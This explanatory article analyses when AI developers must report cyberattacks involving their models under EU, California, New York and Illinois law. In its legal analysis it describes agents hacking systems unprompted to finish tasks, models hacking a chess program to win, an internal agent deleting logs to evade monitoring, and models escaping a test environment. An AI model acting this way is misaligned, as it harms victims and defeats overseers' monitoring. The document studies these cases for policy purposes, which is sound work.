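# Legal duties of AI developers to report cyber misuse of their own models

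## What is the duty, and which laws impose it?

Several governments now require the companies that train the most powerful AI models to tell a public authority about serious incidents involving those models, and some cyberattacks count. The European Union's AI Act has imposed this duty since August 2025 and California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will do the same from January 2027. All four laws cover dangerous AI incidents in general, not only cyberattacks. Under the three state laws, with one exception, a developer has nothing to report until there are deaths, injuries or more than a billion dollars of damage.

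The duty falls on the developer, the company that trained the model. The victim, the organisation whose systems or data were attacked, often has its own reporting duties under other laws.

### Models, weights and agents

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take a great deal of data and computing to produce and can power many different applications. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. The three states identify them as those trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, counting any later rounds of training. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates,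 had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has extra duties. The EU has a comparable class, models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs to it if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

Counting operations is convenient because a company can estimate the number before training. But the number is only an indirect measure of what the model can do, and as Bommasani and colleagues point out, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling. A model below the threshold may therefore still be good at hacking, and an attack with it triggers no duty in the three states. The California Legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that further legislation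 may then be necessary.

Training an AI model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored as ordinary computer files, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 3.3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1.

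An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and left to work through a task in many steps. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. Little of this requires a person. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, listed cyberattacks among the tasks on which people had tried agents with some success, along with online shopping and software development. It also warned that models able to find and exploit weaknesses on their own would lower the skill an attacker needs.

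### What the victim, the developer and the government can see

Suppose that a criminal pays for access to a model, connects it to a command line and directs it at a hospital's network.

If the hospital detects the intrusion at all, its logs may show a login at an odd hour, a new administrator account, or a large transfer of patient files. They may not show that a model wrote the commands, let alone which company's model. Activity too fast for a human might be a hint, but ordinary attack software is also fast.

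If the developer hosts the model and keeps records, it has evidence the victim lacks. It holds the criminal's prompts and the model's outputs, along with account data such as an email address, payment details and the IP addresses from which the customer connected. Where the criminal used an agent, the developer may hold something close to a transcript of the break-in, because the result of every command comes back to the model as its next input. The developer may also find that the same account targeted a dozen other organisations, some of which have noticed nothing yet.

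That record may be incomplete, though. A customer can use the model's output elsewhere, where the developer can't see it. A careful attacker can split the work into requests that each look harmless. And the developer may not be able to tell from the text alone whether the "hospital" was real or a practice network that a security firm had built to test its own staff.

When an attacker uses an AI model against a hospital, the hospital's records could show the government what damage the attack did, and the developer's records could show how the attacker worked and which account was behind it. The government has neither record unless someone hands it over. Matching the two is hard because the hospital may not know that AI was involved, and the developer may not know the hospital's name.

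### How a model comes to be part of an attack

How much the developer can see depends a good deal on how the attack came about, and the laws also treat the possibilities differently.

Customer misuse occurs when a person uses a developer's model to carry out a cyberattack or to help with one. The model's help can range from improving the wording of a phishing email to carrying out nearly the whole operation. Either way, a person wanted the attack to happen and usually used an account to access the model.

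In an unprompted attack, a model breaks into someone's systems without being asked to. An agent given a harmless task might hack a server that blocks its way because that is the quickest way to finish. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a small laboratory example, in which models that were losing at chess sometimes tried to hack the opposing chess program to make it forfeit. An unprompted attack can start with a customer's agent or inside the developer's own offices, where staff run models the public has never used. When it starts inside, only the developer has the records, and it also has the most to lose from sharing them. All three states ask anyone reporting an incident to say whether it was associated with internal use of the model.

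A developer has the least information about misuse when an attacker has stolen the model weights. It may notice the theft, but the thief then runs the model on other machines, and the developer receives no prompts, outputs or account data. If the model is later used in an attack, the evidence will have to come from the victim or the police. A developer that published its weights lacks the same information.

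Bommasani and colleagues distinguish malicious use, where someone sets out to do harm, from malfunction, which includes a model acting outside the control of the people responsible for it. These categories fit the first two situations. The distinction matters because the statutes' main wording on cyberattacks concerns a model acting without meaningful human oversight, which describes an unprompted attack better than it describes most customer misuse.

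### A legal duty and a voluntary threat report

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already publish threat reports that describe accounts they have shut down, what the users were attempting and how they used the model. The reports sometimes include technical details that help defenders recognise the same attacker. Much of what the public knows about customer misuse comes from these reports.

Threat reports are voluntary, so a company chooses which cases to publish, when and in how much detail, and it breaks no law if it publishes nothing. Under a legal duty, the statute specifies which events a developer must report, how soon and to whom, and a public authority can seek a penalty if the developer fails to report. Threat reports are also public, while reports under the state laws go to a government office and are exempt from public records laws.

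California and Illinois encourage, but do not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold. In the EU, signing the code of practice is voluntary, but the duty it helps companies meet is binding.

### The four laws

| Law | Enacted | Reporting duty applies from | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | June 2024 | August 2025; the European Commission can enforce it from August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission |
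| California, SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 19, 2025; amended March 2026 | January 1, 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |

As of early December 2026, California is the only American state whose duty is in force, and Congress has passed no equivalent. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer can satisfy the state duty by meeting a federal reporting standard that the state has recognised as at least substantially equivalent.

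Governor Hochul negotiated changes to New York's RAISE Act with the bill's sponsors, but the text did not yet contain them when Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026) described it in January. The later amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the operative article and replaced it with one whose definitions match California's almost word for word. It also moved the starting date from ninety days after the bill became law to January 1, 2027. Commentary on the RAISE Act from 2025 may therefore describe provisions that no longer exist.

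Illinois followed the same pattern, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* traces much of its law to the other two states. The duty to report incidents under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) begins in 2027. The Act also adds yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider (the EU's term for the developer) of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents. For the first year of this duty, the Commission could not fine providers for ignoring it.

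### Why legislators wanted the reports

The American laws go back to September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding California bill. He asked a group of academics what to do instead. Their report appeared in June 2025, and SB 53 was an attempt to put its recommendations into law.

Bommasani and colleagues placed hacking among the risks for which evidence was unclear but growing, unlike harms such as scams, for which it was already solid. They noted that OpenAI had rated its own models a medium risk in cybersecurity. Google had also reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was capable enough to trigger an early warning, meaning that a successor might soon give significant help with high-impact attacks. Policymakers faced a choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it was too late, and incident reports were one way to get them better evidence.

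The idea of reporting incidents to regulators came from other industries. Airlines report accidents and drug makers report side effects, and regulators look for patterns that no single company could see. Bommasani and colleagues expected that similar reporting for AI would help a government learn of harms that nobody had thought to list in advance, and warn other companies whose systems shared the same weakness. The cost to developers would be modest, since they would pay only when something went wrong, but the cost to government might be large. The federal scheme under which operators of critical infrastructure report cyberattacks was estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, although Bommasani and colleagues thought the benefits would probably be greater.

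Even mandatory reporting systems suffer from underreporting, according to the paper, which gives vaccine reactions as an example. It adds that such systems work best when the reporter also wants the problem known. An AI developer may not. A company may be glad to expose a foreign hacking group that abused its product, but much less willing to report that its own agent broke into someone else's server.

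The California Legislature adopted much of this reasoning. In its findings, it listed "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the possible catastrophic risks, alongside biological attacks and loss of control. It found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public, and it concluded that reporting must be mandatory and standardised. It also said that prompt reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when a model shows dangerous new capabilities.

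The New York State Senate repeated most of these findings but dropped the reference to hacking, so its version mentions only monitoring. The omission has little significance, since the operative definitions still include cyberattacks. Illinois enacted no findings, but Governor J.B. Pritzker gave a reason for the law at the signing. He said that without rules, a handful of companies could evade accountability and leave ordinary people with the costs, the Daily Herald reported.

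The California Legislature wanted authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", but the law it passed falls short of that purpose. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that late amendments, meant to satisfy opponents, narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Reports in those categories are due only after people have been hurt, so they provide poor early warning.

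The advice Newsom received offers some support for the narrowing. Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because broad criteria in other fields had sometimes buried important reports under trivial ones. But they also urged the agencies in charge to review the reports often and revise the criteria in light of them. SB 53 provides for the state's Department of Technology to review each year how the law defines the models and developers it covers, but not how it defines a reportable incident.

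## Which cyberattacks are reportable in California, New York and Illinois?

Very few cyberattacks are reportable in these states. All three require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the definition excludes most customer misuse, however much damage it does. A cyberattack usually counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight and the attack caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A smaller attack counts if someone is injured and either the attacker had stolen the model weights or the developer had lost control of the model.

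### Four kinds of critical safety incident

In SB 53, the California Legislature listed four events, any one of which is a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
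- A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only deception is reportable before anyone has come to harm.

An incident caused by stolen weights or loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, but customer misuse rarely fits either category. A criminal who pays for an account and asks the model to help break into a computer system has not accessed the weights, and no one has lost control of the model in the ordinary sense, since it is doing what its user wants. This kind of misuse is therefore reportable only if it counts as harm from a catastrophic risk, which depends mostly on how that term is defined.

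The definition combines an amount of harm with a type of behaviour. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. That harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

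- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or its user.

### How closely New York and Illinois follow California

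In both definitions, New York and Illinois differ only slightly from California's wording. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act, spells out "fifty people" where the other two states use figures. *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's Act join the items in each list with "or", while California makes each item a separate sentence. The wording on human oversight, single incidents, material contribution and deception is the same in all three.

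The laws differ slightly more in what they cover. California and New York do not count giving outsiders a model as deployment if it is mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. Illinois also excludes access given mainly for research. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges there.

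Two differences between the California and New York statutes could affect how ambiguous cases are decided. California's statute directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and New York's has no such instruction. New York gives its new regulator rulemaking power, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California's agency has no comparably broad power. New York could therefore settle some open questions by regulation, while Californian developers may have to wait for a court.

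### Attacks without human oversight

None of the three states defines "cyberattack". The word might cover anything from a failed attempt to guess a password to the destruction of a power station. It is unclear whether it includes spying, where the intruder copies files but disrupts nothing. The missing definition matters less because the same clause also covers conduct that would be theft or extortion if a human did it. The clause therefore probably covers an AI agent locking a company's files and demanding a ransom, even if a court reads "cyberattack" narrowly.

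The requirement of no meaningful human oversight has a much larger effect. It applies to cyberattacks as well as to the listed crimes, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) summarises the clause as covering "an unsupervised cyberattack". An attack directed by people does not meet the requirement, even if it causes $10 billion in damage.

Legislators in both California and New York had considered broader wording. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, at one stage listed at least $500 million of damage "through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure" as a harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis shows that the bill listed crimes a model committed autonomously separately, so the cyberattack item could include attacks directed by a human. In New York, the State Senate's print of one version of the RAISE bill covered a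 model acting with "limited human intervention". The version that passed in 2025 changed this to "no meaningful human intervention".

California's phrase, which New York has since adopted, may exclude even more attacks because it requires the absence of oversight and supervision as well as intervention. An attacker who only watches an agent's progress on a screen has not intervened, but has arguably overseen the attack.

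The word "meaningful" implies that some human involvement is too slight to matter, but the statutes don't set a threshold. A person who chooses the targets, reads the results and decides at each stage whether to continue is exercising meaningful oversight on any reading. At the other extreme, nobody asked for the attack. It is harder to classify an attack when a criminal types one instruction, to break into a certain company and take whatever is valuable, and comes back the next day.

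The developer could argue that choosing the victim was a meaningful intervention. A state attorney general could reply that the words describe how the model carried out the attack, and that nobody was overseeing it by then. The attorney general probably has the better argument. If a single instruction took an attack outside the clause, the clause would cover little except attacks that nobody had asked for, and the separate provision on evading control already covers most of those.

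It is also odd that an attacker's supervision should count, since a criminal's close attention makes an attack no safer for the victim. "Oversight" could mean supervision by someone trying to keep the model in check, such as the developer, but the statutes refer to any human, and "intervention" is hard to limit in the same way. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, gave major cyberattacks as an example of a critical safety incident at a July 2025 hearing, according to a transcript from the news organisation CalMatters. This is weak evidence that he meant to include attacks directed by people, because he was quickly summarising a bill that later changed.

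### Counting injuries and dollars

An attack must exceed at least one of the two thresholds, so exactly 50 deaths or exactly $1 billion is not enough. Nothing in the definition allows a developer or a court to add the two together. For example, an autonomous attack that seriously injures 40 people and destroys $900 million of property reaches neither threshold.

In July 2025 the bill's threshold was more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final bill lowered that number to 50 and kept the financial threshold at $1 billion.

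Property can be "tangible or intangible", so software, data and trade secrets can count as well as machines. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. This exclusion matters because a listed company can lose a billion dollars of market value on the day it announces a breach.

Other costs are harder to classify. After a cyberattack, a company may lose sales while its systems are down, pay staff overtime to rebuild them and hire lawyers. A narrow reading of "damage to, or loss of, property" excludes all of these. A wider reading treats the cost of restoring a computer system as a fair measure of the damage to it, though that argument is weaker for lost sales. Copied files are also hard to classify because the owner still has the originals, but if the files held a trade secret, they may have lost much of their value.

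### One incident or many

The harm must arise from "a single incident". An earlier draft of SB 53 covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The enacted law omits the last two terms, which would have allowed a developer or a court to add up the losses from a long criminal campaign. A transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) helps to date the change, because the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told a hearing on September 11 that the Assembly had substantially amended the bill since July.

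A court that looked at this history could conclude that legislators chose to leave campaigns out. Even so, the word "incident" might cover some campaigns. If a model releases one program that copies itself from company to company, the whole outbreak might be a single incident. That reading is much less convincing if the model breaks into each company separately, with a different method and on a different day.

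### How much the model must contribute

None of the states explains how large a contribution must be to count as material. The question rarely arises in a fully autonomous attack, because the model did the work. It matters more when the model is one of several tools. If ordinary software finds a weakness in a bank's network and breaks in, and a model only corrects the spelling in the ransom note, the model's contribution is hardly material. A model that finds a previously unknown weakness does contribute materially, even if ordinary software does everything afterwards.

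The statutes also expressly exclude harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. This adds little to the basic requirement, but it confirms that a frontier model's presence in an attack is not enough by itself.

Another exclusion covers information in a model's output if substantially similar information is available from a source other than a foundation model. Under this exclusion, a model doesn't create a catastrophic risk by explaining a well-known software flaw. The exclusion is harder to apply to agents, because their commands are also text and a developer might argue that each one appears in some public manual. The better view is that the exclusion removes risks that come from information, whereas the risk in an autonomous attack comes from what the model does with that information. A third exclusion covers lawful activity of the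 federal government, such as a lawful hacking operation by an intelligence agency.

### Models that evade control

The clause on evading control applies whether or not the incident was a cyberattack and however closely people were overseeing the agent. For example, it covers an agent that escapes from its developer's test environment and then destroys $2 billion of property. The clause is therefore well suited to attacks that nobody prompted.

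An unprompted attack that injures even one person may be reportable without the clause, because loss of control that causes bodily injury is itself a critical safety incident. But no state defines loss of control, so if an agent does something harmful that its user did not ask for and stops as soon as the user tells it to, a developer could argue that nobody ever lost control of it.

The case for applying the clause to customer misuse as well is weak, even under California's liberal-construction rule. A prosecutor might argue that when a customer jailbreaks a model, using prompts that trick it into ignoring its safety training, the model no longer behaves as its developer intended, and that evading the control of either the developer or the user is sufficient. But the statutes refer to a model that evades control, and in a jailbreak the customer does the evading.

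### Whether the harm must reach the threshold

Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to attack a water utility and leaves it to work alone. The attack could have poisoned thousands of people, but the utility's staff notice in time and only six fall ill. Whether the developer must report this depends on the meaning of "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".

On a strict reading, the developer need not report the attack as a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, so it materialises only when harm on that scale occurs. On a looser reading, the risk was that an autonomous attack might do enormous damage, and it materialised when the attack happened and people fell ill. The phrase requires only "harm", with no minimum amount.

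The rule of liberal construction favours the looser reading in California, and so does the purpose of the reports. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in July 2025 that the reports would ensure the tracking of "severe or high-risk events", a wider group than completed disasters.

The strict reading is still stronger. It fits the ordinary meaning of "materialization". Where legislators wanted a low threshold, as with stolen weights, they wrote "death or bodily injury". The Assembly committee also described the late amendments as narrowing the categories. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), republished by the Institute for Law & AI, treats the 50-person and billion-dollar figures as amounts of actual harm.

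A catastrophic risk must also be "foreseeable", so the definition excludes any kind of disaster that nobody could have foreseen, possibly even one that killed thousands of people. A developer would struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable, because the California Legislature named it among the possible dangers in its findings.

### When deception is reportable although nobody was harmed

Suppose an AI agent that a developer uses internally probes other companies' networks, then deletes the log entries that would have revealed this. The agent has deceived its developer to defeat monitoring, outside any test designed to elicit that behaviour. The developer must report the incident if it also "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", even if no outside system was damaged.

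An incident must meet all of these conditions to fall into the category. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's systems. Arnold and Llerena used that event to examine the category and found room for doubt about every condition. Deception is hard to define, especially if it depends on what an AI agent intended. An agent that breaks through a barrier without hiding the fact may just be using every means available to finish its task.

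The exemption for tests applies only to an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. A test of hacking skill has a different purpose, so Arnold and Llerena thought that an unexpected attack during one could still be reportable.

They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet. Almost any improvement in a model makes the possible consequences of its actions more serious, so greater hacking ability alone is weak evidence that this condition is met. An intrusion that does modest damage also falls far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The developer may also need a thorough investigation to find out whether the conditions hold, although a report is meant to alert the government before such questions are settled.

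Customer misuse will almost never qualify as deception, because the model itself must deceive the developer. When a model writes a phishing email, it deceives the recipient. When a customer pretends to be a security researcher, the customer, rather than the model, deceives the developer.

### Four invented cases

The table applies the definitions to four invented attacks, each involving a frontier model. The answers are the same in all three states.

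| Facts | Reportable? | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officers use a model to spy on 20 companies. The model does most of the work, but the officers choose the targets and approve each break-in. They copy designs worth $75 million from each company, $1.5 billion in all. | No | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| A customer asks an agent to cut a shipping firm's costs. On its own initiative, the agent breaks into a port's control system and wrecks equipment worth $1.2 billion. Nobody is hurt. | Yes | "cyberattack", together with the $1 billion threshold |
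| An agent running with nobody watching breaks into 1,000 businesses, one after another. Each loses $3 million, $3 billion in all. | Probably not | "a single incident" |
| A thief copies a model's weights and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. Treatment is delayed, and four patients suffer injuries. | Yes | "results in death or bodily injury" |

The spying campaign would fall outside the definition even if the designs were worth ten times as much. If the officers had left the model to work entirely alone, the developer could still argue that there were 20 separate break-ins, each well below $1 billion. It is also doubtful whether a company has "lost" a design that it still possesses.

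In the port case, whether the attack is reportable depends on what makes up the $1.2 billion. If $700 million was wrecked equipment and $500 million was business the port lost while it was closed, the property damage may be only $700 million, in which case the attack would not be reportable. But if the developer or the customer had lost control of the agent, an injury to one dock worker could make the attack reportable regardless of the amount of damage.

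The thousand break-ins do two and a half times as much damage as the attack on the port, but they would probably not have to be reported. They would be more likely to qualify if the agent had released a single self-copying program that reached all 1,000 businesses. The discarded words "scheme, or course of conduct" would have described the break-ins well.

The hospital attack is reportable even though a person directed it and only four patients were injured, because the rule on stolen weights does not require the model to act autonomously or cause many casualties. If the criminal had made the same attack through a paid account, the developer would have had no duty to report it. The developer would probably also have had no duty if it had published the weights, since downloading them would not have been unauthorised. If the thief had destroyed $200 million of the hospital's data without hurting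 a patient, the theft of the weights would not have been reportable either.

A developer might still dispute that the theft "results in" the injuries, because the thief's decision to attack, the shutdown and the delays in treatment came between them. The statutes do not specify how direct the connection must be. But weights cannot injure anyone by themselves, so the rule would have almost no use if a later human decision always broke the connection.

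### New York's earlier and broader definition

The RAISE Act originally took a different approach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required developers to report a "safety incident", a term that included events in which nobody had yet come to harm. Any known case of "critical harm" counted, which meant 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. So did any of the following, if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

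- a frontier model autonomously doing something that no user had requested;
- the theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of model weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

In *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a clause-by-clause commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) took this to mean that something had gone wrong with a company's safety precautions in a way that made the company more worried. Mowshowitz thought such an event plainly deserved a report, and showed that the report could be just two sentences, one saying that somebody had gained unauthorised access on a certain date and the other that this raised concern about future access.

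Under this definition, the theft of the weights in the hospital case could have been reportable as soon as the developer learned of it, before the thief had chosen a victim. The $3 billion from the thousand break-ins might have qualified as critical harm, because the 2025 text did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Even the spying campaign might have counted as "unauthorized use", if that phrase covers use by a paying customer who breaks the developer's terms. The text was unclear on this, and the developer would still have had to decide whether the campaign was evidence of increased risk.

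Governor Hochul objected partly to that vagueness. In a memorandum issued when she signed the bill in December 2025, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, she criticised it for imposing "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The 2026 amendment lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to more than 50, but removed nearly all reporting of near misses, leaving only deception of the developer.

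### The wider definition for whistleblowers in SB 53

SB 53 gives a second definition of a critical safety incident in a chapter of California's Labor Code that protects employees who raise concerns. Under that definition, the theft of model weights counts if it results in death, bodily injury "or damage to, or loss of, property", with no minimum amount. The chapter also covers foundation models in general, not only those above the computing threshold. If someone used stolen weights to destroy $200 million of hospital data, that would therefore be a critical safety incident under the Labor Code, but not under the rules for reporting to the state.

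The wider definition has a limited effect because the Labor Code chapter uses the term only to identify which employees are protected. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who guards a model's weights against theft would qualify. The protection applies if the engineer reasonably believes that a disclosure reveals either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53's main provisions. Keeping quiet about the hospital's lost data is not in itself such a violation, because the developer had no duty to report it.

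Illinois uses one set of definitions for both purposes, so it has no wider version for employees. New York's amended Act has no whistleblower provisions.

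## What must be filed in the three states, who sees it, and what is the penalty for silence?

A developer that learns of a critical safety incident must send a short report to a state office within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Officials can pass the report to other parts of government, but the public has no right to see it. If a large frontier developer fails to report, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but none of the three laws sets a penalty for them if they ignore it.

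### Deadlines and recipients

The three states define an incident so similarly that a developer that has to report in one will usually have to report in all three. From January 2027, that will mean reporting to four recipients, because Illinois law requires developers to inform both its emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
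| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
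| State's annual report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | First due by January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty for a large frontier developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Penalty for a smaller frontier developer | None | None | None |

In the invented case of the agent that wrecks $1.2 billion of port equipment, suppose the developer learns all the relevant facts at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027. Its New York and Illinois reports are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, and its California report is due by March 16.

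### What the report contains

Each state's form must cover four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- "a short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Illinois also lists the required contents of a report in the reporting duty itself. That list omits internal use, so the question about internal use appears only on the form.

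The phrase "short and plain statement" also appears in the federal rule on how to begin a lawsuit, which requires an outline of the claim but not the evidence for it. For the port attack, a few sentences would be enough. The developer could write that on March 1 an agent running on its model broke into a port's control system without instructions, that the damage exceeds $1 billion, and that the incident did not involve internal use.

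The developer would not have to name the port or the customer, hand over the agent's commands, list the internet addresses the agent used, or explain how it will prevent another attack. Investigators and other possible victims would need these details. An official would learn from the four items that something serious happened, but would have to ask for nearly everything else.

The form requires the date of the incident but not the date the developer discovered it, which is when the deadline starts. An official who receives a report in June about an attack in March cannot tell from the required items whether the report is late.

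In all three states, a developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report but has no express duty to do so, even if the damage turns out to be ten times the first estimate. New York could change this by regulation. Its new office can impose additional reporting requirements, including for information after an incident, according to a law firm's summary, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

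Large frontier developers must also send the states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing, while New York and Illinois must agree to any change. These summaries could give a state early warning, for example if a developer concludes that its internal agents might break into outside systems. But they cover only assessments the developer has made, and they exclude customer misuse.

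### The 24-hour warning

When a developer learns that a critical safety incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. None of the states names a particular authority. After an attack on a hospital, the developer might reasonably choose the local police, the FBI or a health department, and it may have to choose before it knows where the hospital is.

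The 24-hour duty applies only when the danger comes from something that is already a critical safety incident, and every category of incident except deception of the developer requires harm that has already occurred. If a developer sees an unsupervised agent taking over the controls of a water utility, but nobody has fallen ill and nothing has broken, the statutes, read literally, do not require the developer to warn anyone. The duty does apply if the agent has escaped control, has already poisoned one person, and is likely to poison more.

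An attorney general could reply that a rule about imminent danger makes little sense unless it applies before people are hurt. That reading serves the law's purpose better but is hard to reconcile with the definition. The rule would also still be useful if it applied only after someone was injured, because the attack may still be going on.

Wiley's summary adds that a developer that has warned the police must still report to New York's office within 72 hours. New York's wording leaves slight doubt about this because it makes the 72-hour duty "subject to" the 24-hour one. California's 15-day duty has the same qualification, but Illinois left it out. Wiley's reading is still the better one, because the police and the state office need the information for different reasons and the office can review only the reports it receives.

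In all three states, the authority must also be appropriate "as required by law". A court would probably disagree if a developer argued that this limits the duty to authorities that another law already requires it to warn, because the rule would then add almost nothing to existing law.

### The offices that receive the reports

Cal OES takes reports through a secure website run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the state's centre for sharing information about cyber threats. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers and the public can use it. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* directs people to the same centre.

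A hospital that suspects an AI agent of attacking it could therefore file its own report. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. New York's office and the two Illinois recipients have the same choice.

New York's counterpart is the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in September, just over three months before the reporting duty begins. DIGIT opened a registration portal for large frontier developers on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and will also oversee incident reporting.

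The same article says Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit is responsible for enforcing the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. James chose Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it, and was still hiring staff.

Registration should make it easier for New York to notice which developers are not reporting. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large frontier developer to give DIGIT three contacts, renew its registration every two years and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. DIGIT publishes a list of registered companies. After notice and a hearing, it can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information.

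Illinois has similar registration rules, with yearly renewal. California has no register, so Cal OES must work out which companies must report to it. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents but do not have to register in any of the three states.

### Reporting under a federal rule instead

Once a state has recognised a federal standard, a developer can follow it instead of the state's own reporting rules. The standard can be a law, a regulation or a guidance document, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

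The developer tells the state that it intends to follow the federal standard, and the state treats it as complying for as long as it meets that standard. If the developer fails to meet it, it violates state law. A state could therefore make federal guidance binding on a developer that chose to follow it, even if the guidance was voluntary at the federal level.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires developers to send DIGIT a copy of any incident report at the same time as they send it to federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so if every developer switched to a federal standard, Cal OES might receive no reports and have nothing to put in its annual summary.

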